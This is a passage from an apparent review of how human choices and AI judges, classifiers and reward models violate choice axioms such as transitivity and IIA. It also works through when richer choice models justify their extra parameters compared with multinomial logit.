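The errors were probably not just random slips, because the researchers set the models' randomness to its minimum and took the majority of three runs. A consistent bias could also cause such errors. Reversing the order of the answers lowered agreement with humans by 2.0 percentage points for Gemini and 1.7 for Llama, but raised it by 0.5 for GPT-4o, which also had the fewest cycles. With only three judges, this pattern could be a coincidence. The cycles did not noticeably reduce accuracy, since all three judges agreed with humans on 68 or 69 percent of pairs.

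Cycles can still distort a ranking of chatbots. Chawla and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Yi Xu and colleagues in which AI judges chose intransitively, so the ranking depended on which chatbot was the baseline for comparison.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, warn that models' relative judgments can be intransitive and can depend on the set of options. Their main experiment measured a related problem, how often judges' preferences flip after the losing answer is rewritten to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Preferences flipped in about 35 percent of cases when judges compared the two answers directly, but in only 9 percent when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

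These flips don't violate an axiom, because a rewritten answer is a different option, and a reward model could learn that judges like an assertive style. But the same rewriting had a much larger effect when the judge saw the two answers together than when it scored them separately. In a second test, both answers followed every instruction, so a tie was the correct verdict. The judge gave the answers equal scores 85 to 93 percent of the time when it scored them separately, but declared a tie only 2 to 7 percent of the time when it compared them directly. A judge that rarely declares a tie has to choose between equally good answers on some other basis, which could easily create cycles. Separate scoring cannot create cycles, because each answer has only one score.

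### Adding an option to a model's menu

Comparing two options at a time cannot show whether a third would change the odds between them. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested this in Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and gives a probability for each option on a list. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before making almost 300,000 calls. The tasks had right answers, such as matching a bank customer's message to one of 77 kinds of request, so the results are about classification, not preference.

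For each text, the researchers took the right label and the most plausible wrong one, then added a third label. They focused on texts where Jev gave each of the first two at least a 5 percent chance. The odds between the first two labels varied by a factor of just under 1.2 between identical calls. After the researchers subtracted this variation, adding an unrelated label typically changed the odds by a factor of about 1.2, even though that label received at most 0.1 percent of the probability. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label changed them by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7.

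The effect on Jev's decisions was smaller. Over all the bank messages, its top choice changed in 15 percent of cases when the new label was a paraphrase and in 5 to 6 percent when it was not. When an identical call was repeated, the top choice changed in about 1 percent of cases.

The paraphrase corresponds to the blue bus, and Jev violated IIA in much the way a sensible chooser would. Before the researchers added the paraphrase, the right label had an average probability of 66 percent. Under IIA, this should have fallen to about 49 percent, but it fell only to 64 percent because the paraphrase took nearly all its share from the label it paraphrased.

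When the researchers removed the violation by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label, the other labels had almost no influence, but Jev picked the right label 8.7 percentage points less often. A developer who only needs the best label is therefore better off giving Jev the whole list. The violation matters more to a developer who compares probabilities between lists, because lengthening the list to 255 options typically changed the odds between the original two by a factor of nearly three. Rajput and colleagues left a test of regularity for future work.

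### Language models' own preferences

Chawla and colleagues asked seven openly available language models to choose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a driverless car should sacrifice, which of two American cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items. The models judged every pair many times, in both orders and with four versions of the instructions.

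The researchers measured how far each triple fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 70 percent of the time, A should beat C at least 70 percent of the time, so a rate of 65 percent is a shortfall of five percentage points. They compared the average shortfall with the average in choices simulated from a single ranking, with the same kind of noise in every comparison.

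The real shortfall was almost always significantly larger, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 on the driverless car dilemmas. Some triples contained cycles. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

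This rules out a single score with independent, identically distributed noise. Chawla and colleagues call these models "random utility models," but the term usually also covers mixtures of rankings, which their test does not reject. A single ranking could also fail the test if some comparisons were harder than others, as in the gamble experiment by Mellers and colleagues.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores and rate of random guessing. They held out all the choices for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the choices for the other pairs. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model. It helped most on the driverless car dilemmas and half-lives, and little or not at all on jokes and city populations.

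The researchers interpret the rankings behind the moral choices as distinct systems of value, but questions about half-lives have correct answers, so several rankings of half-lives must reflect recurring mistakes. One DeepSeek model also mistakenly placed Denver, the 19th-largest American city, third in two of its city rankings and 41st in its main one. Therefore, when several rankings predict a model's choices better than one does, this does not show that the model holds several sets of values.

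Several rankings do not account for all the intransitivity either. OLMo's choices about half-lives had an excess shortfall of 7.7 percentage points, but the fitted mixture put all its weight on a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a mixture of rankings from errors that are correlated across comparisons.

### Reward models that allow cycles

Huang and colleagues propose a reward model that can represent cycles in human judgments. It keeps the reward and adds a second term, so the log odds that A beats B are

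r(A) − r(B) + c(A, B), where c(B, A) = −c(A, B).

In a simple version, each answer also has a position on a circle, and c(A, B) is the sine of the angle from A to B. Three evenly spaced answers with equal rewards beat one another in a cycle, each about 70 percent of the time. These three rates add up to 2.1, but no mixture of rankings can produce a total above 2. An earlier design, the General Preference Model, has only the cyclic term, though it can use more dimensions than a circle.

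In one test, Huang and colleagues took prompts that each had four answers rated on several qualities, and constructed preferences from them in which three answers formed a cycle and the fourth beat them all. Their model learned these preferences faster and more accurately than the General Preference Model did. Bradley-Terry could get at most five of the six pairs right because it puts the answers in a single ranking. The test shows that the new model can learn cycles, but because the researchers constructed the cycles, it doesn't show that people's judgments contain them.

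To test the methods on ordinary data, they trained reward models on about 80,000 preference pairs and scored them on RewardBench 2, which mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the best of four answers. The table shows each method's best average score for each of two starting language models.

| Reward model | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General Preference Model (cyclic term only) | 56.40% | 70.08% |
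| Huang and colleagues (reward and cyclic term) | 57.63% | 70.95% |

The gains over Bradley-Terry are 1.7 and 0.85 percentage points. Small technical changes to the new model, such as removing a limit on the size of the reward, changed its average by between −1.1 and +0.6 points, so much of the gain could come from such details. Huang and colleagues also point to better results on questions with several equally valid answers, but for Llama the improvement over Bradley-Terry there is one question in 102. Most of the benchmark's questions have one right answer and three wrong ones, so they contain no cycle to predict.

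The gains were larger when the researchers used the reward models to train a chatbot. On a set of difficult prompts, the chatbot trained with the new Gemma-based reward model won 46.8 percent of its comparisons, while the one trained with Bradley-Terry won 40.9 percent. But the first chatbot also had a new training procedure, so the reward model may account for only part of the gain. A language model judged these comparisons, too.

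### Better data for the simple model

A rival approach keeps the Bradley-Terry model and improves the verdicts it learns from. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with the standard Bradley-Terry objective on 26 million curated pairs. People checked some of the verdicts under a strict protocol, and language models guided by these examples checked many of the rest. Their best model averaged 85.8 percent on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 percent for the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times as large.

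An earlier Skywork reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 71.8 percent on RewardBench 2. Its successor, trained on the curated pairs from the same base model, scored 84.1 percent. That gain of 12.3 points is about 14 times the gain over Bradley-Terry that Huang and colleagues got by adding a cyclic term to a reward model with the same base.

The new data set was also more than 300 times as large as the 80,000 pairs that Huang and colleagues used, but size alone does not explain the gain. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model. In a smaller experiment, human checking based only on the conversation and the two answers raised the average score by 0.4 points, while the full protocol, which included search engines and other tools, raised it by 3.2. Liu and colleagues also found that reward models based on Gemma 2 27B with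 altered training objectives did worse on average than the original, though they do not extend this finding to other models.

The curation may have favored Bradley-Terry. In the large automatic stage, the researchers kept many pairs only if the verdict agreed with a reward model trained on human-checked data. That reward model gives each answer a single score, so the filter would tend to remove verdicts that no single score can explain, whether they were mistakes, minority tastes or parts of a true cycle. This may be harmless when one answer is correct. For matters of taste, a fairer comparison would train both kinds of reward model on verdicts that no reward model had filtered, and test them on triples that the same people had judged more than once.

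## What the cases show about the cost of richer models

The table compares the eight bodies of evidence. The last column shows how much predictions of held-out choices improved when researchers dropped the axiom, measured in nats, the unit of log-likelihood. An improvement of 0.01 nats per choice means the model gave the choices people made about 1 percent more probability on average.

| Evidence | Axiom | How often it fails | Size of the failure | Best rival explanation | Held-out gain |
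|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between gambles | Transitivity | 1% to 40% of people, depending on the gambles and the test | 0.15 above the triangle inequality's limit for Tversky's participant 1 | Errors, or a ranking that changes | Not measured |
| Allais-type choices | Independence | 75% of people who had selected it, on questions chosen to provoke violations | 2.3 points of efficiency, compared with 12.5 for ordering and dominance | People misunderstand the axiom | From 85.1% to 85.2% of predictable variation |
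| Decoy experiments | IIA, regularity | From 11 of 91 attempts to 23 of 24 conditions | Up to about 25 points of share | Differing tastes, for IIA only | Not measured |
| Decoys in markets | IIA, regularity | Unclear; no general effect in 140,000 flight searches | 1 to 2 points for wine, perhaps 14% of a jeweler's profit | Menus that depend on the customer | Not measured |
| Household shopping | GARP | 80% of households, but 1% of pairs of periods | 6% of spending | Coupons and changing tastes | None; assuming GARP cut errors by 17% to 31% in an experiment |
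| Travel surveys | IIA | In both San Francisco surveys | 0.017 and 0.030 nats per trip | Menus that depend on travelers' traits | Small |
| Shop sales | IIA, regularity | Clearly for milk and yogurt, not for diapers | MNL loses 0.017 nats per purchase | Tastes that differ between stores, pooled products | 0.005 nats per purchase over the best random utility model, on new menus |
| AI-written text | Transitivity | 5% to 15% of triples for AI judges; little data for people | Up to 9 points short of strong stochastic transitivity | Consistent biases, or several rankings | 0.85 to 1.7 points on a benchmark |

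How often people violate an axiom is a poor guide to how much a richer model would improve predictions. For instance, assuming GARP improved predictions in an experiment where most people violated it. Decoy experiments show the clearest violations of regularity but did not test models on held-out choices, while the best measurements of prediction come from surveys and sales records, where researchers rarely controlled the menus.

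### When extra parameters pay for themselves

*Statistical models, likelihood, penalized likelihood and hierarchical likelihood* (2008) separates a model's error on new choices into the error that remains with unlimited data, because the model is wrong, and the error from estimating parameters with limited data. For a correct model with p parameters fitted to m choices, the estimation error is about p/(2m) nats per choice when m is large. *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation* (2019) gives the same figure and notes that, for a correct model, no method can reliably do better in large samples.

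The following calculation is an idealized illustration of when a wrong model with few parameters predicts better than a correct one with many. Suppose customers choose from menus drawn from ten options, for which MNL has 9 parameters and the context-dependent model has 89. In 5 percent of choices, a context effect raises the probability of picking one option from 0.5 to 0.6. MNL ignores the effect, and the context-dependent model can represent it exactly. On each affected choice, MNL loses

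0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.0201 nats.

Averaged over all choices, the loss is 0.05 × 0.0201, or about 0.001 nats. Estimating the context-dependent model's 80 extra parameters adds a loss of 80/(2m) nats, which equals 0.001 when m is about 40,000. MNL therefore predicts better with fewer than about 40,000 choices, even though it is wrong, and the context-dependent model predicts better with more.

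The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Choices needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 40,000 |
| The effect occurs in 1% of choices | 200,000 |
| The effect occurs in 20% of choices | 10,000 |
| The probability rises to 0.55 | 160,000 |
| The probability rises to 0.7 | 9,700 |
| 1 extra parameter | 500 |
| 10 extra parameters | 5,000 |
| 4,088 extra parameters (a separate choice rate for every menu) | 2 million |

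For small effects, the break-even number is roughly

extra parameters × p(1 − p) / (frequency × shift²),

where p is now the probability without the effect and the shift is the change in it. The size of the effect matters most. Halving the shift quadruples the data needed, while halving the frequency or doubling the number of extra parameters only doubles it. But the researcher can choose the number of parameters, and it varies enormously between models of the same ten options.

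We can check this calculation against the sushi data. The feature model that Tomlinson and Benson fitted has 36 more parameters than MNL, and its log-likelihood was 48 units higher on the 5,000 choices used to fit it. Even useless parameters would have raised the log-likelihood by about half a unit each, or 18 in total, so the real gain is about 30 units, or 0.006 nats per choice. To test prediction, they fitted the models to 3,000 choices. With that many, the expected loss from estimating the extra parameters is 36/6,000, which is also 0.006 nats per choice. The two models should therefore predict about equally well, and there was no significant difference between them in the held-out test.

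The same method gives a break-even point of about 1,900 bookings for the Expedia data, which contain more than 276,000. Extra parameters do almost no harm there, so the bigger concern is whether the context effects are real.

In the San Francisco surveys, whether the context-dependent model is worth using depends on whether travelers' traits are already included. Compared with plain MNL, it breaks even at roughly 800 commuting trips or 1,050 shopping trips, and both surveys are larger than that. For models that already include traits, the log-likelihoods that Tomlinson and colleagues report imply break-even points of about 7,500 and 15,000 trips, and neither survey has that many. Someone forecasting from these surveys should add the traits first and probably leave out the context effects.

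All these figures are approximate. In the main example, fitting MNL to all the choices would raise its prediction from 50 to 50.5 percent, which moves the break-even point by about 5 percent, or more if the effect is common. The formula also fails in small samples. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) shows that the number of observations must be at least proportional to the number of parameters, with a multiplier that grows as the outcomes become more predictable. The requirement is stricter when the model is wrong.

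### Costs that the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that the data can identify every parameter. If all the menus have three options, observing more choices will not help identify the context-dependent model, and a fully general model needs data on every possible menu. Tomlinson and Benson prove that their feature model needs at least one more menu than it has features, and that the average features of those menus must differ sufficiently. Only three of their seven general data sets identified the model. A penalty on large parameters will select one of the many sets of values that fit equally well, but predictions for new kinds of menu then depend on the penalty as well as the data.

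A second drawback arises when a retailer uses the model to decide what to sell. Suppose a shop can offer any of three products, and buying nothing has an exp(u) of 1.

| Product | Price | exp(u) | Revenue per visitor if sold alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 | 1 | $25 |
| B | $12 | 3 | $9 |
| C | $40 | 0.25 | $8 |

On its own, B earns more than C. But adding B to a menu with A cuts revenue from $25 to $17.20 per visitor, because many people who would have bought A buy the cheaper product instead. Adding C raises revenue to $26.67.

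*Customer Choice Models versus Machine Learning* (Feldman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains that under MNL, the best menu always consists of the products that earn the most per sale, down to some cutoff. The shop here therefore has to compare only three menus, and a shop with 30 products has to compare only 30 of more than a billion possible menus. With a mixture of just two MNLs, finding the best menu is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

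Some richer models avoid this difficulty. *Diffusion-Based Data-Driven Assortment Optimization* (2026) describes a Markov chain model in which a customer whose favorite is missing moves at random to another product and keeps moving until she reaches one on the menu or leaves. The model includes MNL as a special case and allows more varied substitution, but a computer can still find the best menu efficiently. It cannot represent the attraction effect, though, because a new product can only intercept customers who were on their way to something else.

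Models with context effects make some design problems harder. *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions* (2020) studies how to add options to a menu so that a given option becomes the favorite of as many people as possible. This problem is NP-hard under the context-dependent model and two others. Some problems are also hard under multinomial logit, such as choosing additions that bring two people's choice probabilities as close together as possible.

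Richer models are also harder to interpret. In MNL, the ratio of two weights measures how much people will pay for faster service, and it is the same for every menu. Tomlinson and Benson give an example in which the amount depends on the menu. A diner puts a weight of 2 on speed and none on the wine list when choosing between two fast-food restaurants, and the reverse when choosing between two expensive ones. Her weight on price is −1 in both cases, so an extra unit of speed is worth two units of price on the first menu and nothing on the second. A restaurant owner would have to know which rivals she is considering before estimating what she will pay for speed.

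The parameters of a context model may mean nothing on their own, because adding the same amount to every option's utility leaves choices unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore interpret only how a third option changes the difference between two others. They also fitted a neural network with effects of every order to the San Francisco shopping trips, then removed all but the effects of single options and pairs. The reduced network had a loss of 1.607 nats per trip, worse than the 1.534 for a model limited to those effects from the start. The pair effects in the full network made sense only in combination with the removed terms.

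This ambiguity is most serious when someone uses a model to judge what is good for people. Economists often measure the benefit of a menu in a logit model by adding up exp(u) for its options and taking the logarithm. Suppose two pension plans both have u = 0, and a decoy that nobody picks raises one plan's share from 50 to 60 percent. There are two ways to fit this change:

- The decoy raises the target's utility to 0.41. The benefit of the menu rises from 0.69 to 0.92, so savers appear to be better off.
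- The decoy lowers the competitor's utility to −0.41. The benefit falls to 0.51, so savers appear to be worse off.

Both versions predict the same choices, so choice data can't show which is right. Both may be wrong if the savers who switched made a mistake they would correct if someone explained it. Each version treats the switch as evidence of what savers want when the decoy is present, but the decoy may have changed only their ability to compare the plans.

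### Options between the simple model and the general one

A mixture suits data that violate IIA but not regularity, as when similar products share buyers. When researchers have recorded the relevant traits, adding them to MNL is usually easier than estimating hidden groups. A mixture's likelihood can have several peaks, and Seshadri and colleagues point out that even an equal mixture of two MNLs requires menus of two different sizes. Chang and colleagues show that a mixed logit also needs enough features for the number of products.

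For a decoy that raises its target's share, a low-rank version of the context-dependent model is a reasonable first choice, because it can reproduce MNL exactly. If every option has a response number of 1 and an influence number of −u, where u is its MNL utility, then option A's utility in the new model is u(A) minus the total of u over the menu. That total is the same for every option, so it cancels and leaves the MNL shares. With ten options and one number of each kind per option, the model has only ten more free parameters than MNL, so it breaks even at about 5,000 choices in the example above.

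The low-rank model works best when a few patterns, such as similar options making each other less likely to be chosen, account for most context effects. It may miss an isolated effect between two products. If a researcher suspects such an effect, adding one parameter for it takes less data and breaks even at about 500 choices.

A penalty can also keep a richer model close to MNL if each option has its own value and the penalty applies only to the context terms. Shrinking every c(A, B) in the context-dependent model toward zero makes all the options equally attractive, which is usually a worse starting point than MNL. The feature model of Tomlinson and Benson separates option values from context terms, and they use a penalty that sets weak context effects to exactly zero, which leaves MNL if no context effects remain.

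The usual trade-off doesn't apply to cycles among gambles. For Tversky's gambles, the difference-weighing model has fewer parameters than MNL, so a shortage of data is no reason to prefer MNL.

When the main doubt is about the cause of a violation, better data may help more than any of these models. Repeated choices can separate cycles from errors, and randomly assigned menus can separate context effects from differences between the people who see each menu. Experimenters can also show an influential menu more often. Showing it to half of the participants instead of 5 percent gives ten times as many choices that reveal the effect, with the same total number of choices. The new menus should resemble the ones that matter in practice. Seshadri and Ugander warn that documented deviations from IIA often conflict in direction and size, so a violation on one menu is a poor guide to choices on others.

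### How the intended use changes the threshold

The break-even calculation applies to predicting choices from future menus that resemble past ones. For these predictions, it does not matter whether a context term reflects the menu or the people who see it.

A much rarer effect can matter to someone designing menus, because the designer can make it common. A decoy that appears in 5 percent of choices this month could appear in all of them next month. A shop can measure the decoy's effect without modeling the whole market. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent in the share of customers choosing the option the decoy favors, it needs about 390 customers on each of two randomly assigned menus. That is far fewer than the 40,000 choices that would justify 80 extra parameters.

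A context term that reflects differences between customers will mislead a menu designer. The menu with the highest predicted revenue is also likely to be one whose revenue the model overestimates, so she should test it on customers before adopting it everywhere.

Feldman and colleagues found that a model that predicts purchases more accurately can choose a menu that earns less revenue. For a week in March 2018, they compared two ways of choosing six products to show more than 5 million Alibaba customers who had received a coupon. Both methods used the same 25 features. Alibaba's machine-learning system predicted purchases much more accurately than MNL, but the menus chosen with MNL earned 28 percent more revenue per visit. The machine-learning system estimated each product's chance of selling without considering the other five, so it would have ranked B above C in the shop example. In a second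 test, with more than 3 million customers and all the available features, MNL's advantage was 3.4 percent.

This is good evidence that a model for designing menus should allow for substitution between products. It does not favor MNL over a context model, because the losing system took no account of the other products on the menu.

Welfare judgments depend on how much a wrong choice harms people, which log-likelihood does not measure. In the main example, a forecaster with 10,000 records would be right to leave out the context effect. But if the choices are between pension plans, a regulator with the same records might still want to ban the decoy. She would first need evidence from outside the choice data that the target is the worse plan, such as its fees or what savers choose after someone explains the fees to them.
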